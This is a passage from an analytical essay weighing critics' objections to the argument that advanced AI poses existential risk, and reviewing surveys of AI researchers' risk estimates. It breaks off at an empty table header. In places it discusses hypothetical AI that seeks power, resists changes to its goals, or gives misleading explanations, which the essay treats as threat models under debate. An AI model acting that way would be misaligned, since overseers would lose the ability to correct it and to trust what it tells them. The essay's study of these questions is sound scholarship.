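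Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, replied to the claim that building advanced AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known thinker, had written on the subject, but had found no clear logical argument for the claim. So he put one together himself:

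1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly in a "hard takeoff" that people have little hope of stopping.
4. Unless the AGI was provably friendly from the start, a hard takeoff would probably produce a system that did not respect people's right to exist.

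Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible. He rejected the second because human values have changed a great deal over time and seemed to him fairly robust. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but thought it very unlikely before some system had plainly shown the intelligence of a very clever human. He expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual. He had no strong view on the fourth premise. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, and proposed building simple early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics by experiment.

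Some of these replies are weak. Human values have changed, but it doesn't follow that a machine with slightly different values would treat people well. Still, Goertzel said which premises he rejected and why, and he agreed that AGI might in the worst case wipe out humanity. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new director, debated him in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012).

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Institute as a possible recipient of donations. In an earlier post, GiveWell (2010) had called it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI's risks, although the post's writer did not think the Institute a strong choice for donors. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) restated the Institute's argument step by step and raised three main objections.

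His first objection was that the Institute's own plan, to work out in theory how to give a very powerful AI goals in harmony with human ones, was too dangerous. Karnofsky was more pessimistic about this than the Institute. Even if it completed the work and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the reasoning, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because he thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

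Next, he objected that the Institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. An agent works out which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but only shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does with a route. Google Maps has no goal that would be served by tricking someone into taking that route. Karnofsky thought most software worked this way and AGI could too, and that the Institute had simply assumed AGI would be an agent. The objection applies to the step about instrumental convergence, since a system that is not trying to achieve anything in the world has no use for resources or for staying switched on.

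His third objection was that the Institute's scenario was much more specific than it looked. He argued that less general AI might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory developed beforehand would be useless. He saw a more than 90 per cent chance that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or nonsensical.

After reading a draft, Muehlhauser generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing", and he put the objection about tools in the second group. Yudkowsky then replied to that objection at length. He pointed out that much software acts without asking anybody, including programs that trade shares or adjust a car's fuel mix. He also argued that a tool that explained its plans would need some way of choosing explanations, and might choose misleading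 ones. If it recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, its users might have to take the recommendation on trust. Karnofsky answered both men in the comments on their posts.

This exchange passes every part of the test for engagement. Yudkowsky gave good reasons to doubt that a tool would be safe, or that people would be content to use AI only as a tool. But he accepted that a tool might still be the right design, so he did not show that AGI had to be an agent.

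These disputes reflect less well on the defenders than their complaint about lazy critics suggests. Goertzel and Karnofsky had both read widely in the Institute's writings, and both found its argument unclear or incomplete. Chalmers, who was sympathetic, wrote that earlier discussion had often been "non-rigorous". An expert who gave up on this material in 2010 might have been impatient, but the writers were partly to blame. Karnofsky also accused the Institute of often attributing disagreement to other people's inferior rationality rather than treating it as a reason to re-examine its arguments.

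Karnofsky, an informed critic, later became much more concerned about AI, and by 2021 he was arguing against waiting for an expert consensus. His change of view does not mean that the Institute had answered all his objections. Even in 2012 he considered reducing existential risk a fairly promising cause for donors.

### After *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave critics a full statement of the argument to respond to. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking took up its warnings, and the website Edge.org published a discussion called "The Myth of AI". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, answered three of the participants in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. The reply says the three had probably not had time to read the book, but might have been responding to arguments they had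 heard elsewhere.

The physicist Lee Smolin wrote that people worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. MIRI replied that neither it nor Bostrom argued this way, and that both expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI scientists did. The correction was fair, but Smolin had rebutted an old version of the case that someone had actually made. Chalmers cites a 1996 article in which Yudkowsky used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, and notes that Yudkowsky later marked it "obsolete".

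The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that such warnings "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". MIRI agreed, but worried that power would still be useful to a machine that did not desire it. It gave the example of a machine that wanted only to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, with much the same results as Bostrom's paper-clip machine. Pinker had supported his objection with a true reason, but the reason addressed a premise that MIRI did not hold.

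MIRI's answer also has a gap. MIRI claims that taking over the world is a good idea for "almost any goal function", but this is easiest to believe of a machine whose goal is to get as much as possible of something. A machine asked for the first thousand digits of pi might stop when it had them. MIRI raises the question of non-maximising goals and refers readers to a chapter of Bostrom's book. A sceptic could reasonably reply that engineers would choose limited goals, and the defender would then have to explain why such goals are hard to specify or why somebody would choose unlimited ones.

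The technology writer Kevin Kelly asked what advantage an AI would gain from making its program unalterable. MIRI answered that a system is more likely to achieve its present goals if nobody changes them. Kelly also wrote that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. MIRI cited the trading algorithms that nearly bankrupted Knight Capital as a counterexample. The loss shows that automated systems can do great damage before anyone reacts, but not that they resist correction.

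In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu and earlier a member of the AAAI panel, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison contains an argument that the problem is too distant for anyone to do useful work on it yet, though people often quote it as a joke at the expense of those who are concerned. The argument assumes that there will be time to deal with the problem once it is closer, which defenders who expect a rapid takeoff deny.

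Journalists contrasted Ng and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, with worried outsiders such as Musk. Alexander replied to such articles on Slate Star Codex with a list of AI and machine learning researchers who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity "and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". They had to be full professors with many highly cited papers or very well-respected scientists in industry. He named ten recent researchers, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind. He added Turing and Good.

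A few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that no real AI researcher is worried, and the list provides them. It is much weaker evidence about researchers in general. Alexander chose people because of their statements, had help from MIRI and another organisation concerned about AI, and did not count those who disagreed. Because of the words "and/or", the list also included people who expected superintelligence without dreading it, such as Hans Moravec, who welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. One reader remarked that an unreasonable number of astrophysicists seem to believe in life on Mars, probably because optimists about such things are more likely to enter the field. A critic could easily draw up a longer list of unworried professors, but neither list would show what most researchers think or which side has the better argument.

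Alexander saw the danger of competing lists and argued that the two sides mostly agreed. Horvitz, whom the press presented as a sceptic, had told an interviewer that the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the chance of disaster was small. LeCun considered an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant, but he too said that people should think about it and design precautions. Readers who saw only the headlines would have thought both men more dismissive than they were.

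Alexander wrote that both sides wanted a couple of bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic, but this understates their differences. The MIRI reply, written before Alexander's post, calls AGI safety a harder challenge than climate change and says that much more of the best talent should move into it. LeCun, who thought there was plenty of time, had asked only for ethics panels and guidelines.

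### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and another former member of the AAAI panel, thought that Bostrom had misrepresented expert opinion, so he surveyed experts himself. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it had honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when the Fellows thought we would achieve it. Eighty of them (41 per cent) replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details.

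| Answer | Share of replies | Number of Fellows | What the answer implies about danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 | Nothing by itself |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 | Nothing by itself |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 | Nothing by itself |
| Never | 25% | 20 | None from superintelligence, but perhaps some from less capable systems |

Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline announcing that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. To get from the survey to the headline, a reader has to accept something like this:

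1. Of the Fellows who replied, 92.5 per cent expect superintelligence in more than 25 years or never.
2. Anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon.
3. What lies beyond the foreseeable horizon is not a threat.
4. So few experts think that superintelligence is a threat.

The Fellows supplied only the first step. Etzioni added the second, and the headline depends on the third. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 30 years and thought it would probably kill everyone would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 500 years and looked forward to it. Even if all 20 who answered "never" saw no danger in any kind of AI, they would be only a quarter of those who replied. The survey also doesn't show what the 113 Fellows who did not reply believed.

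Russell was one of the 54. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell report that he had answered "more than 25 years" and then found his answer used as evidence that he saw no threat. His case is enough to show that the answer does not imply that view. They add that the same reasoning would allow people to ignore climate change, and that Etzioni's headline could equally have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That headline would also be too strong, because a Fellow can expect superintelligence without thinking it inevitable, but it shows that the same figures could be given very different headlines.

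Their main complaint was that Etzioni had not addressed Bostrom's argument, which was that a superintelligent system with badly chosen goals could do almost unlimited harm, and that preventing this might take a long time. Etzioni's survey did not ask about either claim. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near, and he thought the experts in his own survey had put too little probability on late arrival.

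Etzioni had also complained that people who make gloomy predictions about AI ignore its benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that engineers who study nuclear meltdowns are not ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity. They also noted that Bostrom expects enormous benefits if people manage to control AI. Both points are right, but Etzioni could have made a better objection by arguing that the warnings would delay these benefits, which would be a real harm to weigh against the risk.

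Dafoe and Russell's rebuttal is weaker where they appeal to authority. They cite Bostrom's survey of the most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. Unlike Etzioni's survey, Bostrom's included a question about harm. But the 15 per cent covers "on balance bad" outcomes as well as existential catastrophe, so it does not show how many respondents feared extinction. Their list of eminent people who pointed to the risks, including Turing and Marvin Minsky, is open to the same objections as Alexander's list.

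They also tell the story of Lord Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good warning against treating an expert's "never" as final, but it is one memorable case, chosen because the expert was wrong. Physicists have also correctly dismissed many ideas, and people rarely retell those cases.

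Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He wrote that his article had offered "unique data". He said he and his critics agreed that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. They still differed, he wrote, on "the intricacies of the arguments, but time will tell".

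The apology was gracious, but Etzioni did not answer the objection that his data were about timing and his conclusion was about danger. He also gave no reason to think a superintelligent system would be safe. On the test of engagement, the article identifies Bostrom's book but not its main argument, and the response does not correct this omission.

Etzioni could have taken a similar but more defensible position, that the public was frightened of something most Fellows thought at least 25 years away and would do better to worry about other things for now. His survey gives some support to the first half of that claim. To support the second half, he would have needed to show that 25 years is long enough to solve the problem, or that work begun early would be wasted. *MIT Technology Review* seems to have softened the headline later, since AI Impacts found the article in 2019 under a title to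 the effect that most experts consider AI less of a threat than readers might think. That claim would also need a survey that asked about threats.

### Russell's catalogue

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell collected and answered the objections he had met. They range from claims that superintelligent AI is impossible, or too far off to worry about, to suggestions that people could simply switch it off. In reply to Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, he suggests that a better one would be a plan to move the whole human race there without considering what people would breathe. Unlike overpopulating Mars, building AGI is a goal of many companies.

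A catalogue like this helps critics see which replies they still have to answer. Its drawback is that Russell chooses the wording of each objection and gives the final reply. A brief remark to a journalist is also easier to answer than the same objection developed at length by someone who has read the replies.

Karnofsky made a better version of Ng's objection that it is too soon to worry. In a conversation about the Singularity Institute's work that GiveWell (2011) published, and again in his 2012 critique, he compared some of that work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He argued that people who do not know what AGI will look like cannot tell which research will help, so most early theory will turn out to be irrelevant. He did not claim that a danger can be dismissed because it is distant. Goertzel's proposal to learn from simple early systems also improves on Ng's version,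 since researchers would at least have something to test.

This is a strong answer to the claim that a serious danger justifies starting work at once. Dafoe and Russell had partly replied to it in 2016, when they observed that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had clearly stated the problem of giving machines the right objectives in 1960, and that nobody had yet solved it. If the problem stayed the same through more than fifty years of changing technology, some work on it might remain useful whatever form AGI takes. But Karnofsky could cite the same fifty years as evidence that stating a problem early does not make it possible to solve it early. To settle the point, defenders would have to name results from the early theoretical work that researchers could use on the systems they eventually built.

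## What surveys say experts believe

Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows could not show what they thought about danger, because he asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Other people have asked AI researchers about danger several times since 2012, yet the belief that experts dismiss the subject persists. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, still writes that research on catastrophic risk often meets with scepticism, even from experts. In one survey 72 per cent of researchers want more work on AI safety, and in another 3 per cent name existential risk as their greatest worry. Both figures can be right because the surveys asked different questions.

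### From 2012 to 2016

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that some people worried about superintelligent AI while elsewhere the issue was "ignored or considered science fiction". To find out how opinion divided, they surveyed several groups in 2012 and 2013, including a list of 100 leading AI researchers and people from conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI. Slate Star Codex reports that, on average, the whole sample put the chance that advanced AI would end in existential catastrophe at 18 per cent, and the leading researchers at 8 per cent. The lower figure is the better guide to the field, because people who attend a conference on AGI have usually already decided that AGI is worth thinking about.

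Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, drew a more ordinary sample for her 2016 survey. She and her colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences, and 352 of them (22 per cent) replied. They showed respondents a version of the argument for risk by Stuart Russell, in which advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked whether it pointed at an important problem. Eleven per cent said it was not a real problem, and another 19 per cent said it was not an important one. The other 70 per cent thought it was at least moderately important, including 5 per cent who placed it among the most important problems in the field.

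Far fewer wanted to work on it. Sixty-three per cent thought it less valuable or much less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI, and 8 per cent thought it more valuable. Alexander, who mentions in his Slate Star Codex post that the survey's lead author was his girlfriend, found this odd, since a good chance of hostile AI ought to put the problem near the top of the list. He compared the researchers to people who agree that the poor need necessities more than they themselves need luxuries, but keep buying luxuries.

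Some respondents may have been inconsistent in this way, but a researcher could consistently give both answers if they thought AGI was distant and doubted that anyone could usefully study its goals yet. Alexander also slightly overstates the result when he says that 70 per cent agreed with the basic argument that badly aligned AI is a risk. A respondent could think it is an important problem that machines take instructions too literally without expecting them to cause a disaster, let alone extinction.

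### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 and received 738 replies (17 per cent of the people they contacted). In October 2023 they surveyed authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 people (15 per cent) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first reported the 2023 results as a preprint. A peer-reviewed version with the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers both the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

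For one question, respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would one day exist. They divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median probability for the worst outcome was 5 per cent, as it had been in 2016 and 2022. The mean was 9 per cent, down from 14 per cent in 2022, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave the worst outcome at least 5 per cent.

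"Extremely bad" might cover things other than extinction, so each respondent also received one of three more specific questions. All three concerned AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers in 2023 were:

| Version of the question | Number of answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
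| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second row is slightly higher than the first, at 51 per cent against 47. It should be no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, and the gap may be chance. Describing how a disaster would happen may also make it easier to imagine.

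The medians exaggerate the gap. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent once the share of respondents who answer at least 10 per cent passes one half.

Respondents also assessed parts of the argument for risk. The median respondent gave about even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, but only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession two years after high-level machine intelligence arrived. Of eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, the median respondent thought only one was less likely than not, which was that such systems would "take actions to attain power". This is close to the step about instrumental convergence, which proponents regard as central. But a person who gives a step only a 30 per cent chance of being true can still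 see a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and worry about it.

The answers to another question support the critics. Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research. In 2023, 44 per cent answered "to a large extent" and 11 per cent "almost entirely", together a majority. The question does not specify whose concerns or which risks, and many respondents may have been thinking of newspaper readers who fear robots. Still, a typical AI researcher in 2023 could easily have told a reporter that the public's fears were confused, and might not have mentioned seeing a 5 per cent chance of something like extinction.

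### The survey of December 2024

Grace's team collected answers again in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team invited 19,874 authors from the same six venues, and 2,052 (10 per cent) replied. After the team removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

The median answer to the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment was now 10 per cent, and the mean was 18 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, also gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent.

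The median doubled in a year, but most of the jump may come from the rounding effect rather than a large change of mind. About 47 per cent of the three 2023 groups combined gave at least 10 per cent. That share rose only four or five percentage points, to 51 per cent, and the people who replied were not the same.

Researchers also expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, giving even odds of it by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2061 in the 2016 one. They were more worried but still disagreed about what to do. Asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one.

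The newest poll is much smaller. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Thirty per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible, and 8 per cent found it not at all plausible. "Major risk" is a much weaker phrase than "extinction". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently about the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. With 103 respondents, chance could move such a figure by about ten percentage points either way.

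### What researchers worry about most

In June and July 2024, researchers at University College London (UCL) surveyed people around the world who had written AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 replies. The UCL team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank space for the answer, rather than asking for probabilities. They sorted 3,718 answers into categories by hand.

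Only 3 per cent wrote about existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent, followed by misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) and jobs (7 per cent). Hype was at 5 per cent. One respondent said they were worried about bad actors and profit-hungry companies, but not at all about a superintelligent AI going rogue.

The team is right that existential risk is seldom a researcher's first worry. One of its members, Ananya Karanam, goes further in her article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering that the survey "suggests not". The 3 per cent figure does not support this, since the same reasoning would imply that 93 per cent of researchers are unconcerned about jobs and 89 per cent are unconcerned about malicious use. The team also counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4 per cent, although some of those answers may describe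 an early step of the argument for existential risk.

When researchers can choose more than one worry, more of them choose misaligned AI, but still fewer than choose other worries. In December 2024, 83 per cent of Grace's respondents thought that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that the figures for two scenarios about powerful AI with badly set goals were 46 and 43 per cent. Respondents may have rated a scenario highly because they thought it was likely or because it would be terrible, and Grace and colleagues accept that their question cannot distinguish between these reasons.

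Specialists in AI risk also worry about many different risks. In late 2025 a team from MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 of them about 24 kinds of risk. The experts answered anonymously over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons (the Delphi method). When they named their top three risks, weapons and cyberattacks led with 27 per cent, and dangerous capabilities of AI systems reached 22 per cent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

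The specialists also judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes further action. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), however, "catastrophe" here includes financial losses above $100 billion, which one severe hurricane can cause. These figures and Grace's are therefore not estimates of the same thing.

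Some surveys cited in this debate did not ask about existential risk. AAAI's panel on the future of AI research collected 475 replies to a questionnaire for its 2025 report. O'Donovan and colleagues note that 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That bears on whether AGI will be built, the first step of the argument for risk, though other methods might produce it.

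The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also forecasts AI capabilities. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the panel's median expert gave even odds that, by 2030, AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster gave even odds of this happening by 2028.

The table below shows some of the questions side by side. Unless otherwise noted, the respondents are the conference and journal authors in Grace's surveys.

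| Question | Date | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Should society give AI safety research more priority? | December 2024 | 72% |
| Do people's concerns about AI risk come largely from misunderstanding? | 2023 | 55% |
| Is Russell's problem very important, or among the most important in AI? | 2023 | 54% |
| Is the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at least 10%? | December 2024 | 51% |
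| Is it more valuable to work on Russell's problem now than on other AI problems? | 2016 | 8% |
| Is existential risk what worries you most? (UCL) | Summer 2024 | 3% |

A single researcher could belong to most of these groups. She might put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and think society spends too little on preventing it, but work on medical imaging because she believes she can do more good there. She might also think most people who talk about killer robots have no idea how the systems work. If a survey asks what worries her most, she might write "deepfakes" because she saw one that morning. A journalist could use her answers to show either that experts are alarmed or that they are not.

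The question about research is the weakest test of concern, because people can want more safety research without believing in existential risk. Grace defines safety research as any research aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI, and the examples shown to half of the 2023 respondents included bias. The share who want more of it rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2022, 70 per cent in 2023 and 72 per cent in December 2024, so 19 of the 23 points of increase came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

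### Who replies, and how the wording matters

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective, and he argued that asking such questions promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. If many sceptics declined for the same reason, the results would overstate the field's concern. Sceptics might be more suspicious of the survey because Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, provided part of its funding.

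Grace responds to critics of the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and she paid respondents so that people with no special interest in the topic would take part. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95 per cent reached the end, so very few can have quit partway through in protest. Only a quarter of respondents answered a particular question about extinction because the survey software randomly assigned the rest other versions of it. Some critics had assumed that the rest skipped it. Grace also says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias to please funders who wanted bias.

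Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5 per cent. Because they had thought so little about the subject, they are unlikely to have joined the survey to campaign about it.

This does not account for sceptics such as Dietterich, who had thought about the subject and chose not to take part. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10 per cent of non-respondents decline because of their opinions, though she doubts that the share is so high. Suppose the share is 10 per cent, all of these people would have put the risk below 5 per cent, and the other non-respondents think like the respondents. In 2023, 58 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Among everyone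 invited, the share would be about 53 per cent, so the median would still be at least 5 per cent. The same correction to the December 2024 survey would cut the share giving at least a 10 per cent chance from 51 to about 46 per cent, so the median would fall below the reported 10 per cent.

Other differences in who replies have skewed risk estimates both up and down. In 2023 women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People whose first degree was from Asia were also less likely to reply, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction.

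The two teams have criticised each other's work. O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's survey treats researchers as if they had special insight into the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. AI Impacts replies that the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4 per cent, which counts the 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed out of 99,516 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 per cent because they count all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. The great majority of those invited did not take part, and the UCL team did not pay participants.

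The complaint about hidden uncertainty is only partly fair, because Grace's team publishes the spread of answers as well as the averages. In 2023, 64 per cent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The complaint about privileged access is stronger. Grace agrees that the forecasts are not very reliable but thinks they are still useful. People had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and even rough guesses from thousands of researchers refute that.

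The timing forecasts are rough guesses that vary with how the question is asked. Grace's team asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could take over every occupation. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the dates should be close. In 2023, respondents gave even odds of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, and in December 2024 the gap was still 56 years. Respondents who named a year for each given probability put even odds of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who named a probability for each given year put them 34 years away.

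Small probabilities may be even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of AI's existential risk that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower after seeing the odds of some rare events. AI researchers are probably more consistent with numbers, but the difference between 5 and 10 per cent is still not reliable. Experts on AI also lack a track record of predicting AGI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. These are good reasons to doubt that the median accurately measures the danger, but weaker reasons to doubt that many researchers take the danger seriously, which is all the critics' first claim denies.

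### How common dismissal is

None of these surveys asked whether the argument for risk is worth examining. The closest question, in 2016, was about Russell's argument, and 11 per cent of respondents said it did not describe a real problem. Adding those who thought the problem unimportant brings the figure to 30 per cent. Most respondents thought the problem could wait. Outright dismissal was therefore a minority position by 2016 among authors at the main machine-learning conferences who answer surveys, and later results give no sign that it has grown.

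People who do not answer surveys might think differently from those who do. In 2023, more than 1,000 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. Even if everyone who did not reply dismissed the risk, these respondents would be about 5 per cent of the roughly 20,000 people Grace's team contacted. Dismissal would then be the majority view among those invited, and the survey cannot rule that out.

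In at least one part of the field, most survey respondents rejected the idea that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked computational linguists, who study how computers process language, whether they agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause one as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 64 per cent disagreed. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target group took part, and the survey came before ChatGPT, so the result may not reflect what computational linguists think today. But it gave journalists writing in 2022 some evidence that most computational linguists dismissed the danger.

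The views of the people who build the most advanced systems are the hardest to measure. According to its own write-up, the December 2024 survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its sample. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of such companies, several of whom talk openly about extinction. But SMARTmania reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. The interviews show that some people inside the companies are concerned, but not whether most of their researchers are.

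## Whether sceptical researchers know the arguments

Defenders complain that experts dismissed the arguments without engaging with them. Opinion surveys cannot test this, because a researcher who puts the risk near zero may have read widely on the subject or not at all. A test has to ask researchers what they know as well as what they think. Severin Field did this with a questionnaire. An interviewer at Stanford had earlier read the arguments to researchers and recorded their answers.

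### How familiar the terms are

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent. Most of the people he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also approached around 100 PhD students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his survey.

Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Two of the safety terms, the alignment problem and instrumental convergence, name steps in the argument for risk. Scalable oversight means methods for checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people. Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

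| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

According to the study's abstract, only 21 per cent of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results section 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 per cent knew a little about it, so at least 37 per cent had heard of it. The true share is probably higher, because the remaining 63 per cent includes people who had heard the term but knew nothing more. The earlier probability example used 21 per cent as the share of informed experts, which is closer to what the figure measures.

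How much researchers seem to know about the arguments depends on which term they are asked about. Two-thirds knew at least a little about the alignment problem, the central issue in the argument. Hardly any knew coherent extrapolated volition well, but that is one proposed solution, and a person can judge whether the problem exists without having heard of the proposal.

Knowing a term is also different from knowing an argument. Empirical risk minimisation, one of the machine-learning terms, is the textbook name for choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Many people who train models do this every day, yet 43 per cent of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. The same can happen with safety terms. Fifty-one per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, but only 37 per cent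 knew anything about instrumental convergence, so at least 14 per cent must have accepted something close to the idea without knowing its name.

The opposite error is possible too, since someone may know a term well from blog posts that make fun of it. Field relied on people's own ratings and did not ask them to explain anything. His survey is therefore a rough test of only the first part of engagement, identifying the argument.

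### What the respondents believed

Respondents then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns give average ratings.

| Statement (shortened) | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
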